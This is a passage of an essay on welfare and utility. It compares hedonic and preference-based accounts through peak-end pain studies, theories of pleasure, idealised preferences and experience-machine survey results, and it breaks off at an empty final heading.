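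They then make three assumptions about total utility, the value of a whole outcome:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time to an outcome does not change its total utility.
- Raising moment utility at any point never lowers the total.
- Swapping one part of an outcome for a part with higher total utility raises the total for the whole, whatever the other parts are like.

They prove that these assumptions hold exactly when total utility ranks outcomes by

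U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt.

Here u(t) is moment utility at time t, and v is a nondecreasing function with v(0) = 0. The function v is needed because ratings may only rank moments, so a pain rated 8 need not be twice as bad as a pain rated 4. It becomes unnecessary if differences between ratings are also meaningful and if adding the same amount of moment utility for the same length of time to two outcomes never changes which is better. Total utility is then Edgeworth's area, ∫ u(t) dt.

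An example comes from an earlier study that Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe. Participants saw discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. One series was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. If each rating holds for five minutes, the totals are

5 × (2 + 5 + 8) = 75 and 5 × (2 + 5 + 8 + 4) = 95.

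The second episode contains 20 more units of discomfort, but the participants judged it much less unpleasant. Their judgment fits the peak-end average, which is the average of the worst moment and the last one. That average is (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for the first episode and (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for the second.

Some comparisons depend on v. If v is the rating itself, ten minutes at a pain of 8 total 80 and 25 minutes at 4 total 100, so the longer episode is worse. If v is the square of the rating, the totals are 640 and 400, and the shorter episode is worse. But the participants' judgment of the two series is mistaken under any v that counts a discomfort of 4 as bad, because the second series contains everything in the first plus five more minutes of discomfort.

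### When people choose more pain

In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman tested the peak-end rule on 154 patients (Shadmehr, 2013) having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain of the procedure. Kahneman and colleagues report that these ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, although the length varied widely around an average of 23 minutes.

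In a larger study, *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether a gentler ending would change what patients remembered. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary procedure or a modified one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what had come before.

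| | Ordinary procedure | Modified procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 27 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Average pain, from 0 to 10 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort, from 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The extra time improved patients' memories of the procedure, but the trial is weaker evidence that people prefer more pain. Nobody offered the patients a choice between the two procedures. Average pain multiplied by average length was also about 100 for the ordinary procedure and 98 for the modified one, so the two groups suffered roughly the same total pain. Before adjustment, the difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the modified procedure, but the confidence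 interval ran from 2% to 96%. Average pain also predicted patients' memories better than either the peak or the ending did on its own. The conclusion that both hospital studies support most clearly is that people give little weight to how long pain lasts.

The cold-water experiment did offer a choice. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half did the short trial first. The researchers then told the students they would have to repeat one trial and could choose which.

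Of the 32 students, 22 picked the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Students who wanted to minimise their pain would have picked the short one. The students had recorded their discomfort throughout, so the researchers could check the peak-end explanation. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 picked the long trial, compared with only 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the running record, 24 of 37 students picked the long trial.

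On average, the students judged the durations of the trials correctly, but they also said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. One muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people who compare written descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always choose the short one.

So the students' choice resembles the amnesiac's indifference between his toasters. Their decision utility favoured the trial with more total pain, but on reflection they would probably have preferred the one with less. The experiment is good evidence against inferring a person's welfare from her choices. It doesn't favour the hedonic account over the considered-preference account, because the same trial is better on both.

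### Whether an episode has a value of its own

The theorem describes how to add up feelings if feelings are what matter. Kahneman and colleagues leave whether feelings are what matter to a separate value judgment. Rawlette's and Sinhababu's arguments would justify that judgment for every outcome. Someone who rejects those arguments could still judge that feelings are what matter in the cold-water trials, where little besides discomfort is at stake.

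The third assumption poses another difficulty, even when experience is the right standard. It implies that improving one part of a life improves the whole, provided the rest stays the same. Kahneman and colleagues defend it by applying it to feelings instead of events. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, but that difference affects how the walk feels, so the sum includes it.

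This makes the assumption more plausible, but people choose between events, and an event also affects how they feel at other times. Suppose that prolonging a colonoscopy adds 2 units of discomfort, but the patient's milder memory of it spares her 10 units of dread before the next one. The longer procedure has the higher total utility, so she is not mistaken to prefer it. To find this out, a researcher would have to track her feelings long after she left the hospital, and in principle for the rest of her life, because most episodes affect later feelings.

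The cold-water result holds up fairly well against this objection. The after-effects were probably small, and the most immediate one favoured the short trial, since Kahneman and colleagues report that the students felt more intense relief after it. The objection is much more serious for surgery, a job or a marriage. Total utility may still be well defined there, but nobody can calculate it from a record of the episode alone.

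Adding up moments also makes their order irrelevant. A life that begins in misery and ends in contentment has the same total as one with the same feelings in reverse. Sobel cites the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that an event's contribution to a life depends partly on its meaning in the person's story. A hedonist can reply that hope and regret already affect how each moment feels. But if two lives contain the same amounts of every feeling, including hope and regret, the hedonist has to call them equally good. Rawlette accepts this kind of addition, and in her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), written under her earlier surname, Hewitt, she argues that the value of felt goodness is strictly additive.

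### What pleasure is

Psychologists can ask people to rate how pleasant something feels without deciding what pleasantness is. Hedonists have more reason to decide, because some answers make hedonism a version of the preference account. On one theory, pleasure is a distinctive feeling that all pleasant experiences share. On the other, an experience is a pleasure if the person likes it or wants it for its own sake, however it feels.

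The trouble with the first theory is that pleasures seem so different from one another. Sobel compares walking barefoot through grass with someone you love, winning a tense tennis match and eating a good burger. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for a quality common to all his pleasures and found only that he regarded each as desirable. William Alston observed that strong sensations tend to distract us from everything else. If pleasure were a sensation, a pianist would find it harder to concentrate the more she enjoyed playing, but she finds it easier.

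These points count against the idea that pleasure is a separate sensation, like a tickle. They are less damaging if pleasantness is more like loudness. A loud trumpet and a loud drum don't share an extra sound, and turning up a song doesn't distract anyone from it. Sinhababu treats pleasantness roughly this way, as a tone that varies along a continuous scale. He says all pleasures are alike in that having them makes a person feel better.

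Some biological evidence supports a shared quality. Rawlette cites evidence that opiates relieve the badness of physical pain and reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, argues that a single brain network underlies the positive or negative character of all emotions, moods and bodily feelings. But the paper denies that this character is a quality of experience. It treats pleasure as a way of representing something as good, much as vision represents something as red. If that is right, pleasure can misrepresent its object, and hedonists mistake a representation of value for value itself.

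The second theory easily explains what a burger and a tennis match have in common, since both produce the same attitude. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue. Sobel objects that someone may enjoy a faint whiff of scent that would nauseate her if it lingered. Brandt's definition also makes it uninformative to say that Sally keeps buying a certain chocolate bar because she enjoys it, if enjoying it just means being disposed to go for it. And since people can want something without liking it, the definition risks counting a joyless craving as a pleasure. It is safer to define pleasure as an experience that the person likes for itself while she is having it.

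Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher whom Rawlette discusses, argues that the badness of pain cannot lie in the sensations alone, because pain is less horrible when the sufferer relaxes, even though the sensations stay the same. Some patients on morphine say they still feel their pain but no longer find it bad. Korsgaard could say they have lost an aversion, but Rawlette thinks they have lost a separate feeling of badness that normally accompanies the sensation. Rawlette points out that people sometimes pull away from harm by reflex without feeling pain, and that newborn babies feel pain though they cannot plan to escape it. These examples show that the badness of pain is neither a reflex nor a plan, but it could still be a simple dislike of the kind a baby can have.

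If pleasure is whatever experience a person likes or wants for itself, the hedonic account becomes a preference account that counts only preferences about one's own experience. The woman with the letter would rather not be sad, but she would also rather know the truth. The hedonist counts only the first preference, though the second is stronger on reflection. If sadness is bad because of how it feels, the hedonist can say that neither preference matters in itself. But if it is bad because the woman dislikes it, the hedonist must explain why her attitude to sadness counts and her attitude to ignorance does not. The hedonist could claim that the wish to know is a wish for some state of mind, or that it is a moral wish, or that it is irrational. Sobel replies that the first two descriptions fit few such wishes and that the third begs the question. A hedonist of this kind must also decide whether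 to count a person's likings as they are or as they would be if she were better informed, which is the same problem of idealisation that the preference account faces.

Treating pleasure as a distinctive feeling avoids these problems but creates another. If we can identify the feeling without asking whether anyone likes it, we need a reason to think it benefits someone who is indifferent to it. Sobel recalls the philosopher Peter Railton's joke theory that things are good for people to the extent that they contain cholesterol. The theory is clear and gives everything a score, but the score has nothing to do with well-being. Rawlette would answer that pleasure, unlike cholesterol, feels good, but this answer is persuasive only if feeling good is more than being liked.

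### From pleasure to a neural signal

A hedonist who defines utility over a neural signal must also assume that pleasantness is identical to the strength of that signal, or at least that the two rise and fall together in every possible case. The argument for hedonism does not support this assumption.

A hedonist can believe that pleasure is entirely physical and still refuse to define utility over any signal that researchers now measure. Sinhababu identifies goodness with pleasure, much as chemists identify water with H₂O, and someone could go on to identify pleasure with a state of the brain. But that state may involve many parts of the brain working together, whereas the signal researchers measure is usually one quantity, such as the firing rate of neurons in a small region. Raising the firing rate of similar neurons in a dish would presumably produce no pleasure.

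One of Rawlette's examples separates a signal of harm from suffering. Leprosy can destroy the sense of pain, so patients injure their hands and feet without noticing. Paul Brand developed gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned patients when they were harming themselves, but the patients carried on despite the warnings. A colleague told Brand that the signal would have to really hurt. Brand's team then built a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette takes this as evidence that pain has to be both felt and motivating to protect people from injury. The first system registered damage accurately, but nothing hurt, so by the hedonist's second premise nothing about the signal itself was bad for the patient. Rawlette would say the same of brain activity that occurred without any feeling.

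The premise also fits badly with the scope of hedonism. Sinhababu intends his theory to hold for every possible being that can feel pleasure. An octopus has a very different nervous system from ours, and if it feels pleasure, it may lack the signal that accompanies pleasure in people. In that case, a utility function defined over the human signal would give the octopus a score of zero no matter how much pleasure it felt.

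## Utility as the satisfaction of considered preferences

An outcome can satisfy a preference without making anyone feel better or producing any particular signal in the brain, so on the preference account an octopus and a human could both do well despite their different brains. But "preference" can refer to what someone chooses, craves or judges to be better, and utility functions based on these three senses will often rank outcomes differently.

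### Choices, felt desires and judgements

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi describes a heavy smoker called Jack. After much soul-searching, Jack decides that the pleasure of smoking isn't worth the risk to his health, but he can seldom resist the urge to smoke. Harsanyi says "Jack's desire to smoke is stronger than his desire to quit" could mean three things: that he feels the urge to smoke more intensely, that he acts on it, or that he would prefer to have it satisfied if he had to choose between the two. Jack does act on the urge and may well feel it more intensely, but he would prefer to quit.

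These meanings correspond to three kinds of preference. A choice-based preference is what a person picks, or would pick if she could. A felt desire is a pull such as hunger or craving, which draws attention to its object and is close to what Berridge calls wanting. A judgement is a belief that one outcome is better than another. Considered preferences are judgements that have survived correction. Jack's considered preference is to quit, and Harsanyi would take the fact that Jack asked a doctor for help as a sign that he means it.

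Choices are useful evidence of preferences, but they seem to have little importance in themselves. A patient with locked-in syndrome can hardly move, so she makes few choices that anyone could observe, yet how her life goes matters to her as much as other people's lives matter to them. A being might also carry out plans without being attracted to anything or believing that any result is better than another. It is hard to see what such a being would lose if someone blocked its plans.

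Felt desires are harder to exclude. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a mouse in pain, which presumably doesn't think "I wish this would stop". The pain still matters to the mouse, so Tomasik counts this as an implicit preference. Under an account restricted to considered judgements, the mouse would have no utility. A defender of that account could count felt desires in creatures that make no judgements, but would then have to explain why Jack's cravings don't count just because he also has a judgement about them.

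### From actual to considered preferences

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his true preferences. Manifest preferences can rest on false beliefs, bad reasoning or passing emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

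One of Harsanyi's cases shows how the correction works. Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, although medicine A is the best treatment and B would be useless. To illustrate with numbers, suppose recovery has a utility of 1 for Ron and continued illness a utility of 0, and he believes that B has a 90% chance of curing him and A a 30% chance. The expected utility is then 0.9 for B and 0.3 for A. If the true chances are 5% for B and 90% for A, the expected utility of B falls to 0.05 and that of A rises to 0.9, so Ron's considered preference is for A. The correction changes his probabilities but not his utilities, because he wanted to recover all along.

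Information can also change what a person wants for its own sake, but in Harsanyi's model this effect is limited. Someone prefers one concert to another because of features he believes it has, such as fine playing or the chance to meet friends. Facts can show that he is wrong about those features, but idealisation does not change how much he cares about each one, which depends on his temperament, experience and upbringing.

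Harsanyi excludes preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. He also leaves sadism, envy and malice out of the total that society should maximise, even when they remain after every correction. He excludes these on moral grounds, since a well-informed sadist isn't mistaken about what he wants.

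Brandt's procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, works on desires directly. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes his definition of it as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it, in a ideally vivid way". Brandt allowed no praise, reward, punishment or evaluative language, because he wanted only facts and logic to influence the desires. A desire is irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and rational otherwise. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after the therapy. If the professor disliked the city only because his parents used to sneer at it, the dislike might fade once he had pictured his life there often enough.

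Sennett objects that some desires persist however much a person learns. A compulsive eater may know exactly how he is harming his health, and an alcoholic may go on drinking after losing his job and family. Brandt's test classes both desires as rational, which Brandt accepted but Sennett finds absurd. Sennett suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that the therapy neither weakens nor strengthens. But a mother's love for her child might also stay the same whatever she learned, so this category would not separate cravings from aims worth having. Harsanyi can answer the objection more easily, because he asks what the drinker judges best on reflection, and most such drinkers would presumably judge it best to stop.

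The woman with her father's letter poses a different problem. If she knew all the relevant facts, she would already know what her father did and would have no reason to read the letter. Railton's version of idealisation avoids this by separating the adviser from the person advised. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his essays, quotes the thought experiment. An ordinary person A gains full information and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and so becomes A+. We then ask what A+ would want A to want. The woman's better-informed self has no use for the letter but can still want her to read it. She might also advise burning it, since she knows exactly how sad it would make the woman. The preference account favours reading only if the woman would still want to know what her father did once she understood how sad it would make her.

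### The case for the preference account

Harsanyi's main argument rests on what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone is his own wants and preferences. People do want things that are bad for them, but he thinks this makes sense only if what they want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. Ron's doctor can tell him he is wrong about medicine B by appealing to his wish to recover. A friend who tells the woman she is wrong to want to read the letter can appeal to her wish not to be sad, but she has already weighed that wish and found it weaker than her wish to read the letter.

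A hedonist will reply that people can be wrong about their own good even after reflection. The principle of preference autonomy contradicts this but doesn't prove it false. Harsanyi's better evidence comes from examples of what people want. Someone who buys a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. A sports fan enjoys her team's victory because she already wanted the team to win, so her pleasure depends on her desire rather than the reverse. People want real success and affection, and would not settle for an illusion even if they could never tell the difference. In his last, very painful illness, Freud refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly.

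Some of these examples count only against Bentham's psychology. Harsanyi argues that hedonism rules out truly altruistic acts, such as parents' sacrifices for their children. But a hedonist about welfare can accept that parents act for their children's sake and add that their own lives go worse as a result. The examples of Freud and of illusory success are harder for the hedonist to answer, because they concern how a person wants his own life to go.

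On the preference account, an act can make someone worse off even if she never learns of it and it doesn't affect her experience. Tomasik imagines that you are alone in a friend's living room with her diary, which is marked "private". If she will never find out and your behaviour towards her won't change, reading it has no effect on her experience, but it still violates her preference. Liberty Fund's *Utilitarianism* describes a man who enjoys shaving off people's eyebrows and finds an unattended patient in a coma, whose eyebrows will grow back before she wakes. She can still have a preference against being shaved while unconscious, because preferences are lasting dispositions. A hedonist can condemn both acts because people who do such things tend to cause harm, but cannot say that the friend or the patient is worse off.

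Tomasik also appeals to the Golden Rule. He ultimately wants his own preferences satisfied, which doesn't always mean being made happier, so he concludes that the nicest way to treat other people is to satisfy theirs. This argument is persuasive for people who share his attitude. Someone who would rather be happy than get what she wants could apply the same rule and arrive at hedonism, unless the rule means treating others as *they* want to be treated, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish.

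Another argument starts from pain asymbolia, a condition in which people, like the patients on morphine, feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Tomasik infers that a desire for pain to stop is an important part of what makes pain bad, and suggests that pleasure and suffering may themselves be a type of preference. But this desire is a felt one, so the inference, if sound, shows that felt desires matter, not that a considered judgement should overrule them.

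### Preferences about remote matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a problem about preferences that have nothing to do with one's own life. Suppose you meet a stranger on a train who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you strongly want her to recover. You never see her again, and years later, when you have forgotten her, she recovers. If satisfying any of your preferences makes your life better, then her recovery improves your life, which is hard to believe.

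One response is to count only preferences whose satisfaction affects the person's experience. This excludes the preference for the stranger's recovery, but it also excludes the preferences in the diary and coma cases and the wish for real success, which are much of the reason for preferring this account to hedonism. A more promising response is to count only preferences about the person's own life. This includes the friend's preference about privacy and the patient's preference about their body, but still excludes the preference for the stranger's recovery.

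It isn't always clear whether a preference is about a person's own life. In another of Tomasik's cases, a dying grandfather tells you alone that he wants his favourite grandson to have his fortune. If you keep quiet, part of the money will come to you, and you can give it to important charities. The grandfather will never know. Tomasik finds it counterintuitive that a man's preferences can be violated after his death, but he wants his own preferences about the world carried out and is inclined, though not certain, to extend this to others. The grandfather's wish concerns his money and his family, so a theorist could reasonably count it as either a preference about his own life or one about the wider world.

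Counting only preferences about a person's own life also separates what he prefers from what is good for him. Suppose a friend wants to do something for the man who gave up his holiday to pay for the schooling of children he will never meet. She can either buy him a holiday or give the same sum to the school. He would rather she gave it to the school, and reflection wouldn't change his mind. Under this restriction, the holiday is still better for him, so buying it would promote his welfare but go against his wishes.

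Two of the arguments for the preference account therefore support different utility functions. The Golden Rule supports a wide one that covers everything the man wants, including the children's schooling. Measuring how well his own life is going requires a narrower one, limited to his preferences about his life. Someone has to decide which preferences those are, and his own preferences may not settle that. But the wider function has strange consequences. Tomasik considers aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, and concludes that a preference utilitarian must care to some degree whether they succeed.

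### Satisfaction and its objects

The example of the stranger on the train also raises the question of where the value lies when people get what they prefer. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, give opposing answers. Österberg holds that the satisfaction of the preference has value, while Rabinowicz holds that the thing preferred does. If you want the stranger to recover for her own sake, Österberg finds value in your getting what you wanted, and Rabinowicz finds it in her recovery. Rabinowicz's answer fits how people think about their own aims, since you wanted the stranger to get well, not your own desire to be satisfied.

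Österberg and Rabinowicz trace their disagreement to different moral standpoints. Österberg's reading suits a detached spectator who wishes everyone well without sharing their wants, and Rabinowicz's suits a participant who imagines being each person in turn and takes on that person's preferences. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubt that detachment leads to Österberg's reading. They ask why a spectator who has no reason to care about the things people want would care that people get them.

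For one person with fixed preferences, Rabinowicz's and Österberg's readings rank outcomes the same way, because her preference is satisfied exactly when the thing she prefers comes about. The readings can differ when preferences change. Suppose people now want the rain forests to survive even in a world where nobody cares about them. Rabinowicz holds that the forests' survival would have value in that world. On Österberg's reading it would have none, apart from any other preferences it served. A government that persuaded everyone to stop caring about the forests and then felled them might do no harm on Österberg's reading.

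McNaughton and Garrard conclude that Rabinowicz's theory isn't a form of utilitarianism, because it can assign value to a world that contains no one to benefit. Van Roojen (1996) agrees about the version that relies on our actual preferences, but suggests another in which a person's good consists of the things she desires. If people had different desires, different things would be good for them. This version can measure an individual's welfare, because it ties each good to a particular person. But it gives up the fixed standard, and so loses Rabinowicz's protection against the government that changes what people want.

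### What idealisation leaves unsettled

Parfit also imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He cares about his pleasures and pains on every other day in the usual way, and he minds pain on a Tuesday as much as anyone would once the day comes, but he never cares about it in advance. He will choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows how bad the agony will be and has made no other mistake of fact or reasoning, so Harsanyi's corrections appear to leave the preference intact, and a utility function built on it ranks the agony above the ache.

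Brandt could predict that the preference would fade if the man kept vividly imagining the agony. It might, but if it didn't, Brandt would have to call it rational. A better reply, drawn from Tomasik's treatment of people who take reckless risks, is to count the preferences of the person's future selves as well. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, and that preference outweighs a slight ache on Wednesday. This gives the right answer, but it means his considered judgement on Monday doesn't settle what is good for him. Harsanyi can't use this reply as his theory stands, because he defines utility by a person's present informed preferences and deliberately leaves out past and future ones.

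Considered preferences may also fail to fit any utility function. Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats and knows everything relevant about them. She cares equally about rent, light and quiet, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on more of these criteria.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Light | B | C | A |
| Quiet | C | A | B |

Suppose a woman choosing between three flats prefers A to B because it is cheaper and quieter, B to C because it is cheaper and brighter, and C to A because it is brighter and quieter. No utility function can represent these preferences, since A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. More information about the flats won't help. A theorist can require her to revise one of the three preferences, but the facts don't determine which, and each revision gives a different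 ranking.

Tomasik considers a person who would refuse one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. If she would also refuse any chance of torture, however small, her preferences violate the continuity axiom, and no ordinary utility function represents them. Tomasik suspects that such people misjudge the torture or discount the future bliss, but he admits that they may keep their view after being told this. In that case, he would treat the preference as extremely strong but finite. This lets him weigh it against other people's preferences, but it is no longer the preference she states.

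Even coherent preferences can depend on the procedure used to form them. A man deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger may be too frightened to donate if he watches the operation before he meets the patient. If he meets the patient first, he may watch the same operation and still donate. Harsanyi would rule out a decision made in a panic, but the man's reluctance or willingness could be steady rather than panicked. Brandt's requirement of vividness doesn't help choose between them, because the operation and the meeting are both vivid.

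Tomasik finds it troubling that idealisation has no unique result, but he thinks it better to choose a plausible procedure than to avoid idealisation. It is hard to say what makes a procedure plausible. If a theorist picks the one whose results seem sensible to him, his own values enter the utility function. This matters especially to Railton, who wants a person's good to consist of natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton's analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

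A more cautious approach is to accept only the rankings that all reasonable procedures produce. Under any of them, Ron would prefer medicine A, since he was wrong only about the means to something he wanted. They might give different results for the kidney. The accepted ranking would therefore be partial, and several utility functions would fit it equally well. It would be most complete where people's mistakes are about means.

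### The brain as an electorate

Tomasik proposes a view between the hedonic and preference accounts, based on the idea that a person isn't a single agent. He compares the brain to an electorate. Some neurons and subsystems push towards going to bed, others push towards staying up to answer a comment online, and the larger coalition decides what the person does. If staying up wins by 55% to 45%, the preference for it is weak, because the margin is only 10 points. When someone's hand is in scalding water, far more neurons vote strongly and the result is a landslide, so the preference to pull the hand out is much more important.

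Tomasik thinks a hedonist could answer the Golden Rule argument by saying that if a person contains several selves that respond differently at different times, they all count, and respecting only the one that controls her behaviour may neglect the others. This answer also gives less authority to what people say about their preferences, because they may be confused, misinformed or trying to fit in. Tomasik suggests that the brain's response during an event should arguably carry more weight than predictions or memories of it.

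If every vote has the same weight, counting the losing votes doesn't change the outcome of a single choice between two options. Suppose the woman with the letter is split 55 to 45 in favour of reading it over burning it, and all 45 votes for burning come from subsystems that respond to sadness. Reading wins whether her brain or a theorist adds up the votes. If the theorist doubles the weight of subsystems that register pleasure and displeasure, including these, burning wins by 90 to 55. Tomasik gives such subsystems the most weight, chiefly to handle minds in which a fault reverses the effect of feelings on choices. He allows other subsystems to override these if they seem to be legitimate voters rather than a kind of voter fraud, but he gives no rule for telling the two apart.

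Tomasik worries that the view could justify what he calls neural authoritarianism. Suppose a woman's neurons would on balance accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a trip to an amusement park, but she refuses the kick. His intuition is that nobody should force her, though he feels sorry for the neurons that miss the rides. If she wanted the deal and her neurons were against it, he would be more inclined to stop her. He also notes that an outsider could easily judge what her neurons want less accurately than she could by introspection, and that the power to overrule people in this way would cause resentment and invite abuse by authoritarian leaders.

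Under idealisation, an outsider can also say that someone doesn't really want what she asks for. But a doctor who says this to Ron can explain about the medicines, and Ron can come to agree. The woman who refuses the kick, by contrast, may do so even though she already knows everything the scientist knows about her neurons.

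## Cases in which the two kinds of utility give opposite verdicts

Tomasik estimates that his selfish preferences match what would make him happiest about 90% of the time. A utility function also has to rank the outcomes on which the two differ. Philosophers study these outcomes with corner cases, which are extreme or artificial situations in which measures that usually agree give different results. In several of these cases, the preference account gives no definite verdict until someone decides whether to count the preferences a person has now, those she will have later, or those of people who do not yet exist.

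### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain while it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares this with Nozick's 1989 version, in which the user stays for life and forgets that she plugged in. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick expected most readers to refuse and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel.

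Suppose a novelist has 40 years left, and her moment utility would average 2 in ordinary life and 6 in the machine. The hedonic totals are 40 × 2 = 80 and 40 × 6 = 240, so she should plug in. On the preference account, the answer depends on what she wants. If on reflection she wants to write a good novel, and not just to feel that she has written one, the machine frustrates her preference even though she will believe it has been satisfied. Someone who wants only the experiences would do better inside. The encyclopedia counts this last verdict against the preference account, since most people think that a life in the machine is not a good one. A defender can answer that different lives suit different people.

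Utility defined over a neural signal that rises with pleasure is also higher in the machine than in ordinary life. But the simulated novel raises that signal indirectly, and an electrode that raised it directly would give even higher utility.

Hedonists usually respond that people refuse to plug in for reasons that have nothing to do with the value of reality. Rawlette argued that people cannot see where such judgments come from, so the judgments need not reflect what is good in itself. Matthew Silverstein went further and claimed that all our desires, including the desire for reality, come from the pursuit of pleasure. According to the encyclopedia, people's refusals look like a counterexample to Silverstein's claim, but a weaker version is plausible: the thought of plugging in is distressing, and people avoid immediate distress even when that means less pleasure later, as they do when they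 put off going to the dentist.

### Experiments on the machine

If people refuse because they value reality, they should also want to leave a machine they are already in. Adam Kolber proposed this test in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard later ran it with undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the door, explains that because of a mix-up the participant's whole life has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them. One group was told nothing about their real life. A second was told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, a third that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and a fourth that their real life was not at all like the one they knew.

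De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. But his reversal makes that bias favour the machine instead of removing it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to neutralise the bias. Weijers gave some first-year philosophy and marketing students Nozick's original scenario and told others about a stranger called Boris. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. The students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on other people.

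*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that both of Boris's possible lives were equally happy. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) went back to asking people about themselves. The machine offered far more enjoyable experiences, including time with improved versions of the user's favourite people, but no contact with anyone real. A second group was also told that all their friends and family had already moved into machines of their own and would have no further contact with them either way.

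| Study and scenario | Respondents | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard: leave the machine for an undescribed real life | Up to 24 students | 54% |
| De Brigard: leave for a life unlike the present one | Up to 24 students | 41% |
| De Brigard: leave for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard: leave for wealth in Monaco | Up to 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers: Nozick's original scenario | 79 students | 84% |
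| Weijers: Boris, with the machine more pleasant | About 80 students | 45% |
| Rowland: Boris, with both lives equally pleasant | 81 people online | 90% |
| Weijers (2019): choosing for oneself | 140 people online | 58% |
| Weijers (2019): the same, with friends and family already in machines | 101 people online | 32% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that the difference between 54% and 50% amounts to about one student. The gap between his prison version and Weijers's result for Nozick's scenario is far too large to attribute to small samples, but prison differs from ordinary life in more than familiarity. Weijers's series is better evidence of how much the status quo matters. His 2019 slides divide the 40-percentage-point shift between Nozick's scenario and the Boris scenario into three steps. Removing distracting details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and giving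 the stranger a history in both worlds for the other 12. The last step had a similar effect in an earlier run, in which 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had lived in both worlds, compared with 45 of 93 for a Boris who was simply offered a place.

Basil Smith suggested that people who seem biased may be holding on to something valuable. Anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses every friend she has known. *Experience machine experiments*, which reports a survey of individual differences, describes this loss as a possible rational explanation of the status quo result. Weijers's 2019 figures support this explanation, since the share who accepted the machine rose from 42% to 68% when people could no longer keep their families by staying outside.

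Hedonists have trouble explaining that rise. The machine already offered simulated relationships with the same people, and these would have been more enjoyable than the real ones. If respondents had cared only about how their relationships felt, losing the real ones should have made no difference. However, some respondents may have been thinking of their duties to their families, despite instructions to ignore those duties.

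Many people disregard the rules of the thought experiment. According to the encyclopedia, 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would break. Among people who chose reality, Guido Löhr later found similar problems in the answers of 46% of philosophers and 39% of others. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than others across versions of the case.

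People's answers also depend on how the choice is worded. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with a pill. According to the encyclopedia, 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill, but the results may not be comparable. A pill that lifts someone's mood doesn't change her perception of the world, so she is choosing between pleasant feelings and feelings that fit her situation, rather than between pleasure and reality.

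### What survey answers can show

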